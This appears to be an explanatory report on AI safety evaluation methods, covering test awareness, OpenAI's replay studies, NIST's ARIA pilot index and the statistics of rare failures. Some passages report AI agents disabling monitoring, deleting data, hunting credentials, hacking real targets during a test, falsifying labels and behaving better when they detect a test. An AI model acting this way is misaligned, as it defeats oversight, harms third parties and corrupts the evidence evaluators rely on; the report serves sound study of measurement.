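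Test results could hide a lot of misbehaviour if a model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of test runs, recognises half of the runs as tests and always behaves well in those. It then misbehaves in 2% of the other half. If the two halves are otherwise alike, we would expect a rate of 2% in use. But the situations most likely to prompt misbehaviour may also be the most obviously artificial. If the model would have misbehaved in 20% of the runs it recognised if it had not recognised them as tests, its rate on the same tasks in real use would be (20% + 2%) / 2 = 11%.

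A system's behaviour can also look worse because it recognises a test. In AISI's supply chain test, Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only targets that it has correctly identified as fake, the results are much weaker evidence of danger. However, models from other companies have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then acted outside their instructions. AISI was still running experiments on this when OpenAI published the system card.

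The clearest way to find out whether signs of a test change a model's behavior is to give it the same tasks with and without those signs. Comparing runs in which the model mentioned a test with runs in which it didn't can't replace this experiment, because those runs may differ in other ways.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make a test look less like a test by building it from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), a team at OpenAI, describe one method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take a conversation that someone had with an older model, remove identifying details and keep everything up to the last answer. The new model writes its own last answer. Software labels the new answers, and the researchers use the share with a given fault to predict how common that fault will be after release. They can later check the prediction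 against the actual rate.

OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as lying about tools. The Decoder reports that the simulation correctly predicted error trends 92% of the time. That is a good result, but it covers only the direction of change. A prediction that a fault would fall by half would count as correct even if the fault fell by only a tenth.

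In the comparison of Astra and Sol on employees' tasks, OpenAI used a version of this method for agents. It replayed 54,218 coding tasks with each model and counted serious violations, such as deleting stored data or disabling a monitoring system without approval. Astra had 34 (0.063%) and Sol had 73 (0.135%). The gap is too large to be due to chance if the tasks were independent, though the margin of error on Astra's count is about 11 either way.

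Four features of the method limit what these figures mean:

- OpenAI replayed only the last part of each task. If Astra's earlier actions would have led somewhere else, the replay can't show it.
- Another language model made up the responses of the tools. When a judge model had to pick the real run from a pair, it picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time. A perfect simulation would get 50%.
- A monitor found the violations by reading the models' reasoning. Since Astra is less likely to write down incriminating thoughts, the monitor may have missed more of its violations than of Sol's.
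- All the tasks came from OpenAI's own staff, who probably use coding agents differently from a small shop or a hospital. OpenAI itself says the results don't directly measure safety for outside customers.

The totals also don't show that one behavior got worse. The monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys.

### Who is missing from data on real use

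Developers, journalists and regulators also collect data on real use. These data avoid artificial prompts, but each source leaves some people out, and a count of cases means little without a measure of how much people used the system.

| Source | Who or what it misses | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy-preserving analysis of conversations | People who don't share their data, and other companies' products | The conversations analysed |
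| Developers' prevalence figures | Faults that the software doesn't detect, and use that the developer can't see | Messages, conversations or users, whichever the developer chooses |
| Incident databases | Harm that nobody noticed or reported | Usually unknown |
| Mandatory reports | Events and companies that the rule doesn't cover | Known only if the rule demands it |

In a privacy-preserving analysis, software removes identifying details and labels the conversations, and the company publishes only totals. OpenAI analyzed only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. People who discuss an eating disorder or a crime may be less likely to allow this. If so, the data would leave out some of the conversations in which a bad answer does the most harm.

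A prevalence figure is the share of real use that has some fault, and it depends heavily on the denominator. Suppose a million people each have 20 conversations in one week, with 10 answers per conversation, and 2,000 of those people each get one dangerous answer. The developer can truthfully report that 0.001% of answers, 0.01% of conversations or 0.2% of users were affected, a 200-fold range.

Incident databases usually collect cases from the news or from volunteers. They are good for finding out what can go wrong, but not how often it does. The OECD monitor, for example, counts incidents without giving a figure for how much AI systems are used.

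Even the numerator, the number of incidents, is often unclear. In the summer of 2026, AISI discovered that agents in one of its cyber tests had targeted real people and organisations on the live internet. It found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the test's 122 runs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that researchers tied all 19 to "a few connected behaviors", so a database could reasonably record one incident, ten or nineteen.

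We know how many runs there were only because this was a test, so we can calculate that 8.2% of them went wrong. That rate doesn't apply to ordinary use. CyberScoop quotes AISI as saying that it had allowed internet access and disabled the filters, "conditions that do not reflect how frontier models are made available to the public".

### The lesson of driverless cars

Reports that companies must file can be a bad basis for comparison, even though the requirement seems to solve the problem of missing cases. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, September 2026) uses driverless cars to show why.

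California required companies testing driverless cars on public roads to report their mileage and every disengagement, which is when the automated system stops driving or a human takes over. Miles per disengagement isn't a reliable way to rank the companies, because they tested different vehicles on different roads and didn't all report in the same way. The reports also left out simulations, private roads and some testing outside California. The state's vehicle department describes the reports as records of each company's activity, not as a comparison between companies.

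A low disengagement rate could be a bad sign. A cautious company might tell its drivers to take over at the first doubt, which would raise its rate but make the streets safer.

Federal crash reports measure something closer to what people mean by unsafe, but they have different faults. The first reports may be incomplete or unverified, several reports can describe the same crash, and some companies learn more about their crashes than others. A company with more cars on the road will also tend to have more crashes, and the data don't include the miles driven needed to adjust for this.

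A study of Waymo's driverless taxis did have enough mileage. It compared the taxis' crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers. Lin and colleagues consider this stronger evidence, but its strength still depends on whether the human estimates match the cities, roads and conditions in which the taxis drove. Waymo also had to take part in the study because it had the data. Lin and colleagues call this the tension between access and independence, since the people who know most about a system often have an interest in the result. OpenAI's replay studies have the same weakness.

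Lin and colleagues propose settling five things, which they call an evaluation contract, before comparing deployed systems. The last column, which isn't from the paper, applies these to a comparison of two chatbots by reports of harm to teenagers.

| What to settle | For driverless cars | For two chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Does a disengagement mean that the car was unsafe? | Does a report mean that the chatbot caused harm? |
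| Exposure | How many miles did each company drive? | How many conversations did each have with teenagers? |
| Domain | Which roads, weather and traffic? | Which languages, subjects and products? |
| Capture | What did each company log and report? | How easily can a family complain, and who classifies the complaint? |
| Governance | Who has the data and who chose the comparison? | Can outsiders check the developer's records? |

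The paper contains no new data and doesn't test the contract on a real comparison. It also leaves open how well the lessons apply to other kinds of AI. Exposure is probably harder to define for chatbots than for cars, where it can be measured in miles, because conversations vary so much in length and content. One may be a request for a recipe and another a month of talk about suicide.

### When the mix of use changes

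Even a complete set of records can mislead if people use two systems for different things. The overall failure rate is a weighted average:

overall rate = sum of (share of use × rate in that context)

Suppose a chatbot fails on 2% of homework questions and 10% of medical ones. If 95% of the questions it gets are about homework and the rest are medical, its overall failure rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 10% = 2.4%. If the questions are split evenly, the same chatbot's failure rate is 6%.

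The mix can also reverse a ranking. In a hypothetical example, company A's cars have 10 disengagements per 100,000 miles in cities and 1 on motorways, while company B's have 20 and 2. A's rate is half of B's on both kinds of road. But if A drives 90% of its miles in cities and B only 10%, A's overall rate is 9.1 and B's is 3.8, so ranking the companies by overall rate would put the worse one first.

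Statisticians correct for this by applying the same mix to both systems, which they call standardisation. With an even split between cities and motorways, A has 5.5 disengagements per 100,000 miles and B has 11. The same method works for one system over time. If the chatbot's failure rate falls from 10% to 8% on medical questions and from 2% to 1.5% on other questions, but the share of medical questions rises from 5% to 20%, its overall failure rate rises from 2.4% to 2.8%. With the old mix, it would have fallen to 1.8%.

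A hospital or school can use the formula to adapt a published test result to its own use if the publisher gives a separate rate for each context. It estimates from its records what share of its use falls in each context, then recalculates the total. The calculation that converted Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates into unsafe answers per 100,000 queries worked the same way.

Reweighting corrects only the share of prompts from each context. If the medical prompts in the test were clearer than the questions patients ask, the 10% rate is wrong for the hospital, and reweighting won't fix it. Reweighting also can't produce a rate for a context that nobody tested. For example, a hospital with many Somali-speaking patients can't use the English rate for them, since results can differ a lot between languages.

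### No failures in 300 trials

Very safe systems create a different problem, because a test may find no failures at all. This doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails at rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 5%. A rate above 1% would therefore have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so if 300 tests produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1%. For other large values of n, the limit is roughly 3/n, which is called the rule of three.

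A failure rate limit of 1% still allows up to 10,000 failures a day if a system is used a million times a day. To show with the same confidence that there is less than one failure a day, testers would need about three million trials without a failure. Testing driverless cars presents the same difficulty. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a driverless fleet would have to cover 300 million miles without one to show that it was no worse. Lin and colleagues also cite earlier research estimating that hundreds of millions of miles are needed.

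The fourth and highest severity level in OpenAI's monitor is for actions that belong to a broader harmful plan. The monitor found no such actions in Astra's 54,218 replayed tasks. The rule of three gives an upper limit on their rate of about 55 in a million tasks. If the monitor caught only half of such cases, the limit would double.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, and test prompts often aren't. Suppose the 300 trials are 30 requests in ten wordings each. If a model that refuses one wording always refuses the other nine, the test really has 30 trials and the limit is about 10%. In less extreme cases, a common approximation is

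effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of wordings per request and r is the correlation between their results. With m = 10 and r = 0.5, the 300 trials count as about 55 independent ones, and the limit is 5.5%. At a million uses a day, that would allow 55,000 failures a day instead of 10,000. Testers can't estimate r from a test with no failures, so they have to take it from similar tests in which some models failed.

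The limit also applies only to requests like those in the test. Attackers look for requests that make the system fail, so their success rate can be far above the limit.

Apollo's tests of Astra included 20,000 runs of a data-labeling research task in which the prompt explained the harm wrong labels would do. Astra falsified no labels. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the rate of falsification is 0.015%, but only for that task with that explanation. Without the explanation, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), more than ten times that limit.

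## What happens when opinions and observed behaviour are combined in one index?

Combining test results with users' opinions seems sensible because each can reveal problems that the other misses. NIST tried this in a pilot called ARIA 0.1 and published the results in November 2025. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications. People talked to the applications and filled in questionnaires about them, and annotators read the conversations. NIST combined the questionnaire answers and the annotations into one index, and published enough of the component scores for readers to work out how much the users' opinions contributed.

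The pilot scored only "validity and reliability risk", roughly the risk that an application fails to do what it is meant to do. Breaking a safeguard counted towards this score, but so did giving an unhelpful or long-winded answer. NIST's *ARIA Participation and CoRIx*, an earlier set of slides, included plans for separate branches for safety and fairness.

### Three tasks and three kinds of test

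The applications were chatbots, and each took on at least one of three tasks. NIST chose harmless tasks to stand in for more serious risks.

| Task | What the chatbot must do | What the task stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without giving away the plot | Leaks of private, proprietary or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | Suggest meals that fit the user's diet and preferences | Risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias |
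| Pathfinder | Help plan a trip | Confident false statements |

In model testing, a single engineer typically ran a fixed list of prompts, with three for TV Spoilers, five for Pathfinder and eight for Meal Planner. Seven of the Meal Planner prompts were requests for 4 July hamburgers and hot dogs, with changes such as a nut allergy or a $50 budget. In red teaming, people tried to make the chatbot break its guardrails. In field testing, people used it for something they might really want, such as a recipe. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports 51 red teamers and 19 field testers.

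A guardrail in ARIA covers both what a chatbot must withhold and what it must share. A chatbot therefore violates the TV Spoilers guardrail if it reveals who dies in the last episode or refuses to name an actor's other shows.

### Questions for annotators and users

Seven annotators labelled 508 conversations, as NIST's pilot report (2025) sets out. Their questions fell into five categories:

- whether a risk was present and the chatbot had violated a guardrail
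- whether the content was relevant and adequate
- whether the conversation met the user's needs and how it ended
- whether the chatbot came across as confident, persuasive or evasive
- whether the answers were useful and up to date

Amironesei's *The Role of Annotation in ARIA* explains that annotators start with the guardrail question, which also received most of their attention. Of their 1,582 sets of answers, 964 were in the risk category and only 65 concerned content quality.

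Other people can check most of the annotators' labels against the recorded conversations, but a few labels, such as whether the user was dissatisfied, are closer to guesses about what another person thought or felt.

Field testers rated the chatbot's information from 1 to 7 on scales such as unhelpful to helpful. They also said how far they agreed that the chatbot had revealed spoilers, suggested food that conflicted with their diet or given false travel information. The index uses their answers to that question and their ratings for helpfulness, accuracy, completeness and satisfaction. NIST also asked whether people trusted the application, but left trust out of the index. For red teamers, the index uses the number of attacks they said had succeeded and their rating of how relevant the answers were. NIST classes both as "user perception", although a count of successful attacks is closer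 to a record of behaviour than to an opinion.

### The index as a tree

NIST calls the index the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx). Greenberg and colleagues describe it as a measurement tree. The individual answers are the leaves, and each node above them summarises the nodes directly below it by a stated rule, up to a single score at the root. The rule can be an average, a maximum or something more elaborate, and it can differ between nodes.

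NIST first converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier. A helpfulness rating of 6 out of 7, for example, becomes 1.67, because it is one sixth of the way from the best rating to the worst. The scores then go through four steps:

1. Summarise everyone's answers to each question, which gives an item score.
2. Combine the item scores from each source, using the median for field testers and the mean for everyone else.
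3. Average the annotators' score and the users' score within each kind of test.
4. Take the highest of the three test scores.

NIST published the results for three of the applications.

| | A (Pathfinder) | B (TV Spoilers) | C (Meal Planner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing, annotators | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming, annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Red teaming, users | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
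| Field testing, annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing, users | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Overall score | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns that comparing the columns is not meaningful, because each column is a different application doing a different task. The table can show how the sources and rules affect each application's score, but not that A is safer than C.

For B, the field annotators' seven items average 3.58 and the field testers' five items have a median of 5.00. The field testing score is the mean of these two figures, 4.29. Red teaming scores 3.55 and model testing 2.29. The overall score is the highest of the three, 4.29.

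Greenberg and colleagues list the mean and the median as rules for field testing but don't specify which rule applies to which source. The published numbers fit only the version above. Applying it to the item scores reproduces every figure in the table to within 0.01. However, two of C's user item scores, 2.03 and 3.59, can't be medians of whole-number ratings from 1 to 7, so NIST may have summarised those answers in another way.

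### The score without user opinion

Anyone can recalculate the overall scores from one source at a time.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sources, as published | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
| Annotators alone | 3.52 | 3.75 | 6.30 |
| Users alone | 2.24 | 5.00 | 3.05 |

Removing the users' opinions raises A's score by 0.64 and lowers B's by 0.54. A's users were more favourable than the annotators, so their opinions had offset some of the problems the annotators found. B's field testers were less favourable than the annotators, and without the testers' opinions, B's highest score comes from red teaming instead of field testing.

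C stays at 6.30 because NIST used the highest of the three test scores as the overall score and collected no user opinions in model testing, where an engineer ran a script. C's score therefore comes entirely from annotators reading the answers to a handful of scripted prompts. If all of C's field testers and red teamers had given it perfect ratings, it would still have scored 6.30. Their complaints would have raised C's score only if their average score had been above 8.86 in red teaming or 9.04 in field testing, which is close to the worst possible.

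User opinion has the same weight as the annotators' labels in two of the tests, but its effect on the final score ranges from nothing to half a point or more. A reader who knows only that the index "combines" the two sources can't tell how much user opinion affected a given application's score.

### Mean, median or maximum

The rules for summarising matter as much as the choice of sources. The table below uses both sources throughout and changes one rule at a time.

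| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
| Mean of field testers' items instead of the median | 2.88 | 3.55 | 6.30 |
| Mean of the three tests instead of the maximum | 1.99 | 3.38 | 4.16 |
| Median of the three tests instead of the maximum | 2.36 | 3.55 | 3.39 |

Replacing the median with the mean for field testers lowers B's score by 0.74, more than removing the users does. The field testers' item scores for B were 5.00 each for unhelpfulness, incompleteness and dissatisfaction, 1.67 for inaccuracy and 0 for spoilers, so the median is 5.00 and the mean is 3.33.

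A median summarises many people's answers to one question well, because one careless answer hardly affects it, but it works less well across different questions. The question about spoilers was the only one about breaking the guardrail, yet it had no effect on B's score from field testers. Three of the other four items are already at 5.00, so the median would be 5.00 whatever users had said about spoilers. The worked example in NIST's slides takes the median of the answers to each question and then the mean across questions, which would have let the spoiler answers affect the score.

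The maximum suits a measure of risk because a low score on one test can't offset a high score on another. But it also favours scores that are too high by chance. If an application's true risk were 4 in all three tests and each result had a standard error of 1, the highest of the three would average about 4.8. Adding more tests would raise that average further, even though the application hadn't changed. C's 6.30 comes from the test with the fewest conversations, and Greenberg and colleagues point out that its high item scores rest on small samples.

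### Why annotators and users differ

In field testing, annotators and users judged the same conversations. Users gave A and C lower risk scores than annotators did, and gave B a higher score.

Part of the gap arises because users and annotators answered different questions. The annotators marked down "low-value information", meaning padding, and the index has no user item about it. Leaving out the annotators' item removes about half of the gap for A and two-fifths of the gap for C. The item scored 7.41 or 7.42 for all three applications in field testing and 4.69 for all three in red teaming, which is odd because the chatbots do different tasks. The whole pilot had only 65 sets of content annotations, so the item may be a poor measure of any particular application.

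Two pairs of questions are similar enough to compare directly.

| Field testing | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| User dissatisfaction, as judged by annotators | 1.14 | 3.06 | 1.79 |
| Dissatisfaction, as reported by users | 1.67 | 5.00 | 1.67 |
| Guardrail violation, according to annotators | 3.42 | 3.26 | 2.50 |
| Spoilers, false information or unsuitable food, according to users | 3.33 | 0.00 | 3.33 |

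The two sources nearly agree on dissatisfaction for A and C, which supports the idea that much of their overall gap comes from the choice of questions. For B, they disagree on both pairs. Users strongly denied seeing spoilers, yet they found the chatbot unhelpful and incomplete. B may have been too cautious, which would fit all these scores. Annotators count withholding harmless information as a guardrail violation, but the users' question asked only about spoilers. In that case, both groups noticed the same behaviour, but the index recorded it in different places.

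The second pair also shows a problem with the scale. A user who "disagrees" that the chatbot gave false information adds 3.33 to the risk, because only "strongly disagree" counts as 0, whereas an annotator's "no" has no such degrees. A's scores of 3.42 and 3.33, though close, may therefore mean that annotators found violations in some conversations while the typical user reported none.

Users may also miss real faults. Someone with coeliac disease may be happy with a marinade that contains soy sauce, without knowing that soy sauce usually contains wheat. NIST didn't have users cook the meals or take the trips before rating them, so users had little chance to discover such faults.

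This is a less convincing explanation for the largest contrast in the data, between C's 6.30 in model testing and its 2.03 from field testers. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems that annotators spotted, that C may struggle with single scripted prompts, or that the prompts may not resemble real use. On the five items that both tests share, annotators gave C 6.30 for the scripted conversations but only 2.84 for the users' conversations. Most of the contrast therefore comes from differences between the conversations, and users overlooking faults can explain only a small part.

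Annotators can be wrong too, because they don't know what the user wanted. An annotator may think a list of restaurants is incomplete when the user wanted a short one. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) tested a similar task, in which outsiders read conversations between users and a recommender system. A single annotator's rating of user satisfaction had a reliability of only 0.30, where 1 is perfect. Averaging several annotators' ratings raised it to 0.69. In ARIA, the category that includes user dissatisfaction has 391 sets of annotations for 508 conversations, fewer than one per conversation, so there was little averaging to reduce this error.

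### Limits of the pilot

The harmless tasks made it possible to test the method without endangering anyone, but they weaken any conclusion about serious harms. Developers train models heavily to withhold instructions for weapons but probably hardly at all to withhold the ending of *Friends*, so a chatbot could easily be good at one and bad at the other.

Only four people annotated risk, and only two annotated each of the other categories. They answered the guardrail question "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times, so 29% of the clear answers were "yes". In a smaller set of answers that NIST describes as calibrated, 49 of 267 (18%) were "yes". Calibration may not explain the difference, since the two sets may cover different conversations, but readers can't treat either figure as the actual rate of violations.

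NIST also waited until after testing to decide which questions should count towards validity and reliability. There is no sign that it picked questions to favour an application, but deciding afterwards leaves more room for choice and helps explain why the annotators' and users' questions match so poorly.

The trees also differ slightly. B's tree includes a red-teaming item on whether the chatbot failed to adapt, but the data for that item are missing for A and C. Without that item, B's red-teaming score from annotators would be 3.95 instead of 3.75. NIST published no margins of error, so it is unclear whether a difference of 0.2 is meaningful.

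The pilot also measured less than the index's name implies. NIST defines contextual robustness as an AI system's ability to maintain its performance in a variety of real-world contexts. Each published tree covers one application doing one task, so it compares kinds of test but not countries, languages or groups of users.

### Keeping the components visible

NIST answers most of these objections by saying that nobody should use the root alone. The slides state that the "score is whole tree" and that readers can look at any branch they need. Mark Przybocki of NIST made a similar point to GovCIO in *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, describing a structure that lets evaluators zoom in.

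NIST published the item scores and the rules, which made every recalculation above possible. This is an advantage over an index that publishes only totals. A developer who saw only B's total of 4.29 might tighten the chatbot's spoiler guardrail, which could make it even less helpful. The branch scores suggest that the problem is incomplete answers.

Greenberg and colleagues also show how to compare two trees without relying on the root. If both have the same structure and rules, one application ranks as less risky only if its score is no higher at any node. Otherwise the trees stay unranked. A low score at one node therefore can't offset a high score at another, but this method will rarely produce a ranking. If one application had an 80% chance of scoring better on each of ten independent items, it would score better on all ten only 11% of the time. A buyer who has to choose would then compare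 the root scores or decide which branches matter most.

Showing the components doesn't give the root score a clear meaning either. B's score of 4.29 is halfway between what annotators found in the text and how users felt about the answers, and it doesn't correspond to any single property of the chatbot. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that trees may make it harder for developers to game a metric, but the pilot didn't test this. They say that, without better measures of uncertainty, trees are more suitable for describing a model than for comparing it with others.

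NIST has continued with the approach. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* reports that a task group in NIST's AI consortium will support an ARIA toolkit for assessing risks and impacts. On 18 September 2026, Jensen, Przybocki and colleagues published NIST's *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which outlines the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. NIST ran the pilot itself, and the manual now helps other evaluators plan their own evaluations, but it doesn't make the pilot's three scores any more comparable.

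NIST plans to link questions to the construct while designing them, and to align the annotators' questions with the users'. This change, announced in the pilot report, is the most useful one for anyone planning such an evaluation. In TV Spoilers, for example, both groups could answer the same two questions, one about revealed spoilers and one about withheld information. If users then reported no spoilers where annotators found several, the difference could no longer be due to differently worded questions.

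## When are separate metrics more useful than an index?

The developer of NIST's application B could do little with an overall score of 4.29, but could act on the item scores, which pointed to incomplete answers. But separate metrics need far more data than an index, they produce false alarms, and someone has to decide what to separate. Researchers who measure governments faced most of these issues two decades ago, and the idea of an "actionable" indicator comes largely from their work.

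### Indicators for reformers

In 2000 the World Bank began looking for measures of governance that would help people reform it. Knack, Kugler and Manning (2002), in *Second Generation Governance Indicators*, a draft of an article published the next year, write that the existing indices had drawn attention to governance but didn't help reformers work out what to change. The indices weren't specific enough, and many governments didn't accept them. The new indicators had to come from a transparent process that others could repeat, cover many countries, be accurate, and measure either a particular institution or a defined output.

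One of their examples is the time between the end of a government's financial year and the day its audited accounts reach the legislature. Anyone can check this, and a government can see that a shorter time would be better. But either the ministry that prepares the accounts or the auditors may be causing the delay, so even this indicator doesn't show who has to work faster.

The World Bank later opened a data portal for actionable governance indicators. Global Integrity, an organisation that assesses anti-corruption rules and receives money from the Bank, reported that the portal held more than a thousand indicators from 12 sources. It contrasted learning that "corruption is bad here" with learning that high costs stop journalists from using a new access-to-information law. *Actionable Governance Indicators* (2011) likewise describes a shift from broad concepts to actual mechanisms. Its example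 is rules that make officials disclose their income and assets, where some indicators cover the law and others cover its implementation.

Separate metrics for a law and its implementation are useful because a law is much easier to change than what officials do. Kaufmann and Kraay (2008) warn in *Governance Indicators* that an "actionable" indicator isn't always "action worthy", meaning that a better score may have little effect on anything people care about. In 2006, all 41 countries in one set of indicators had made it illegal to accept a bribe, and 38 had an anti-corruption commission or something similar. The 41 countries included the United States, which ranked 23rd of 207 on control of corruption, and the Democratic Republic of Congo, which ranked 200th.

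An AI company can improve its result on "has a child-safety policy" by publishing a policy without changing its chatbot. The rate of dangerous answers to children matters a great deal, but like other measures of outcomes, it doesn't show on its own which change would improve it.

### What a safety metric has to state

An actionable metric lets an identified party see what to change and whether the change worked. The finding that a system "is less safe abroad" allows neither. Suppose the finding is about a bank's chatbot, and testers sent it 400 requests in Thai and 400 in English for help impersonating bank staff. The table uses invented figures to turn the finding into an actionable metric.

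| What to state | In the example |
|---|---|
| Property | Refusing to help anyone impersonate bank staff |
| Context | Thai-speaking customers, the bank's mobile app, filters on, September version |
| Unit | Share of test requests that get usable help |
| Exposure | About 600 such requests a month in Thai |
| Uncertainty | 18 of 400, or 4.5%, with a 95% interval from 2.9% to 7.0% |
| Threshold | No more than 2% |
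| Who can act | The developer's team for the Thai filter |

The exposure figure turns the failure rate into an amount of harm. If real requests resemble the test, 600 × 4.5% gives about 27 unsafe answers a month, or between 17 and 42 allowing for the uncertainty. Exposure can also change which fault ranks first. Yu and colleagues list Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates as 80.6% for violence and extremism and 84.8% for sexual content, so it failed more often on violence. But sexual content made up 5.93% of the real conversations they used for comparison, and violence 0.79%. Multiplying failure rates by these shares gives about 90 unsafe answers per 10,000 queries for sexual content and 15 for violence. (Their table gives different totals for these two categories, which don't follow from their formula.) A developer would still have to weigh how bad each answer is.

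Whoever sets a threshold should specify whether the estimate must be below it or the developer must show that the true rate is. The Thai result is clearly over the 2% limit because its whole interval is above 2%. In English the chatbot helped with 5 of the 400 requests, or 1.3%, with an interval from 0.5% to 2.9%. That result is under the limit only if the limit applies to the estimate. If the developer has to show that the true rate is below 2%, the English version hasn't passed either, and it would need about 1,400 requests at the same failure rate to do so.

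Rismani and colleagues found that many of their 791 measures lack guidance on where a meaningful threshold would be. They borrow terms from safety engineering, in which an attribute of a system becomes a hazard when it crosses a set criterion, and the hazard can then lead to harm. Without a threshold, the Thai team knows that 4.5% is worse than 1.3% but not whether 3% is low enough.

Naming the team doesn't prove that the filter is at fault, because the Thai prompts might have been harder or the judge less accurate. The team should rule out both possibilities first. Suppose it then repairs the filter and the chatbot helps with 6 of 400 new requests. The rate has fallen by 3 percentage points, with an interval from 0.6 to 5.4, so the repair probably worked. The team should also check that the chatbot still answers customers who ask how to recognise a fake bank employee.

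### 12,000 prompts are not many

This metric covers one property in one context. A test that separates ten countries, four age groups and three settings has 10 × 4 × 3 = 120 cells, and 12,000 prompts leave only 100 for each. The margin of error on a failure rate p from n independent prompts is

1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )

At a rate of 50%, the margin of error is 9.8 percentage points for one cell and 0.9 points for all 12,000 prompts together. At a rate of 10%, the cell's margin is 5.9 points. Comparisons between two cells are less precise because both rates are uncertain. When both rates are near 50%, the margin of error for their difference is 13.9 points.

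Halving the margin of error takes four times as many prompts. Testers would need 48,000 prompts to reduce the margin to about 5 points in every cell, and a person who spent one minute checking each answer would need 800 hours. Reducing it to 1 point would take more than a million prompts.

The same 12,000 prompts give much more precise estimates for each country on its own. The margin of error is at most 2.8 points with 1,200 prompts per country, and 1.8 points with 3,000 per age group. So testers can usually report results by country and by age group, as long as they don't break them down by both at once. They would then miss a fault that appears only in a combination, such as one that affects Thai teenagers using a school product. If they have reason to expect such a fault, it's better to add prompts for that combination than to spread them over all 120.

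### False alarms

Suppose the chatbot's true failure rate is 10% in each of the 120 cells. Testers compare each cell's measured rate with 10% and flag the cell if a difference that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. They will flag about 120 × 0.05 = 6 cells, even though the true rate is the same in all of them. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹²⁰, or 99.8%. A newspaper could then cite one of these results as evidence that the chatbot is unsafe for pensioners in Spain.

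The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 120 comparisons, testers would flag a cell only if its p-value, the probability of observing a difference at least as large as the one found if no true difference existed, was below 0.05 / 120 = 0.00042. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or less.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict. It allows some false alarms but is designed to keep their expected share of the flagged cells at 5% or less. Testers sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the first with 1 × 0.05 / 120, the second with 2 × 0.05 / 120, and so on. They then flag the cell with the last p-value below its limit and all the cells before it.

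| Position | p-value (invented) | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00042 | 0.00042 |
| 2 | 0.0006 | 0.00042 | 0.00083 |
| 3 | 0.0011 | 0.00042 | 0.00125 |
| 4 | 0.0060 | 0.00042 | 0.00167 |

If all the later p-values are also above their limits, Bonferroni flags one cell and Benjamini-Hochberg flags three.

Both corrections make real faults harder to find. If one cell's true failure rate is 15% and the others' is 10%, a test with 100 prompts will flag it about 40% of the time without a correction and less than 10% of the time with Bonferroni. This is hard to justify if the failures are dangerous answers to children, because missing the fault would do more harm than the extra testing a false alarm requires.

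A second round of testing often works better than a strict threshold. Testers can use a loose threshold to flag cells, then test each flagged cell with 100 or more new prompts. Rechecking six false alarms would take 600 prompts, and on average fewer than one would be flagged again. The first round's figures for flagged cells are also likely to be exaggerated, because those cells were flagged partly through bad luck, so testers should report the rate from the second round. If they had a reason to worry about Thai teenagers before seeing any results, they can test that cell without correcting for the other 119.

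### Partial pooling

Testers can also adjust the rates themselves. A cell with 20 failures in 100 prompts probably had some bad luck if the average cell has 10. Partial pooling moves each cell's rate towards the average, and moves it further when the cell has less data:

pooled rate = w × cell's own rate + (1 − w) × overall rate

w = B / (B + C)

Here B is the variance of the true rates between cells, and C is the variance that chance adds to one cell's result, which is roughly p × (1 − p) / n. If the overall rate is 10% and the true rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, B = 0.03² = 0.0009. With 100 prompts in a cell, C = 0.1 × 0.9 / 100 = 0.0009, so w is 0.5. The cell that failed 20% of the time then gets a pooled rate of 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%. With 400 prompts, w would be 0.8 and the pooled rate would be 18%.

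Testers don't know B in advance, but they can estimate it from the results. If the 120 observed rates have a variance of 0.0018 and chance accounts for 0.0009 of it, the estimate of B is the remaining 0.0009.

Pooling makes the rates more accurate on average, reducing the typical error in this example from 3.0 points to 2.1. It also prevents many false alarms, since the most extreme cells move the most. But it assumes that the cells' true rates vary around a common average, and a group with a particular reason to be worse off doesn't fit that assumption.

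Suppose the chatbot's true failure rate for Thai teenagers in schools is 25%, perhaps because they use slang that the filter doesn't recognise. With 100 prompts, the pooled rate will average about 17.5%, so the cell will usually pass if the limit is 20%. With 25 prompts, w is only 0.2 and the pooled rate averages 13%, which makes the group look almost like the others. Small groups usually have the least data, so pooling is most likely to hide problems in the groups testers know least about.

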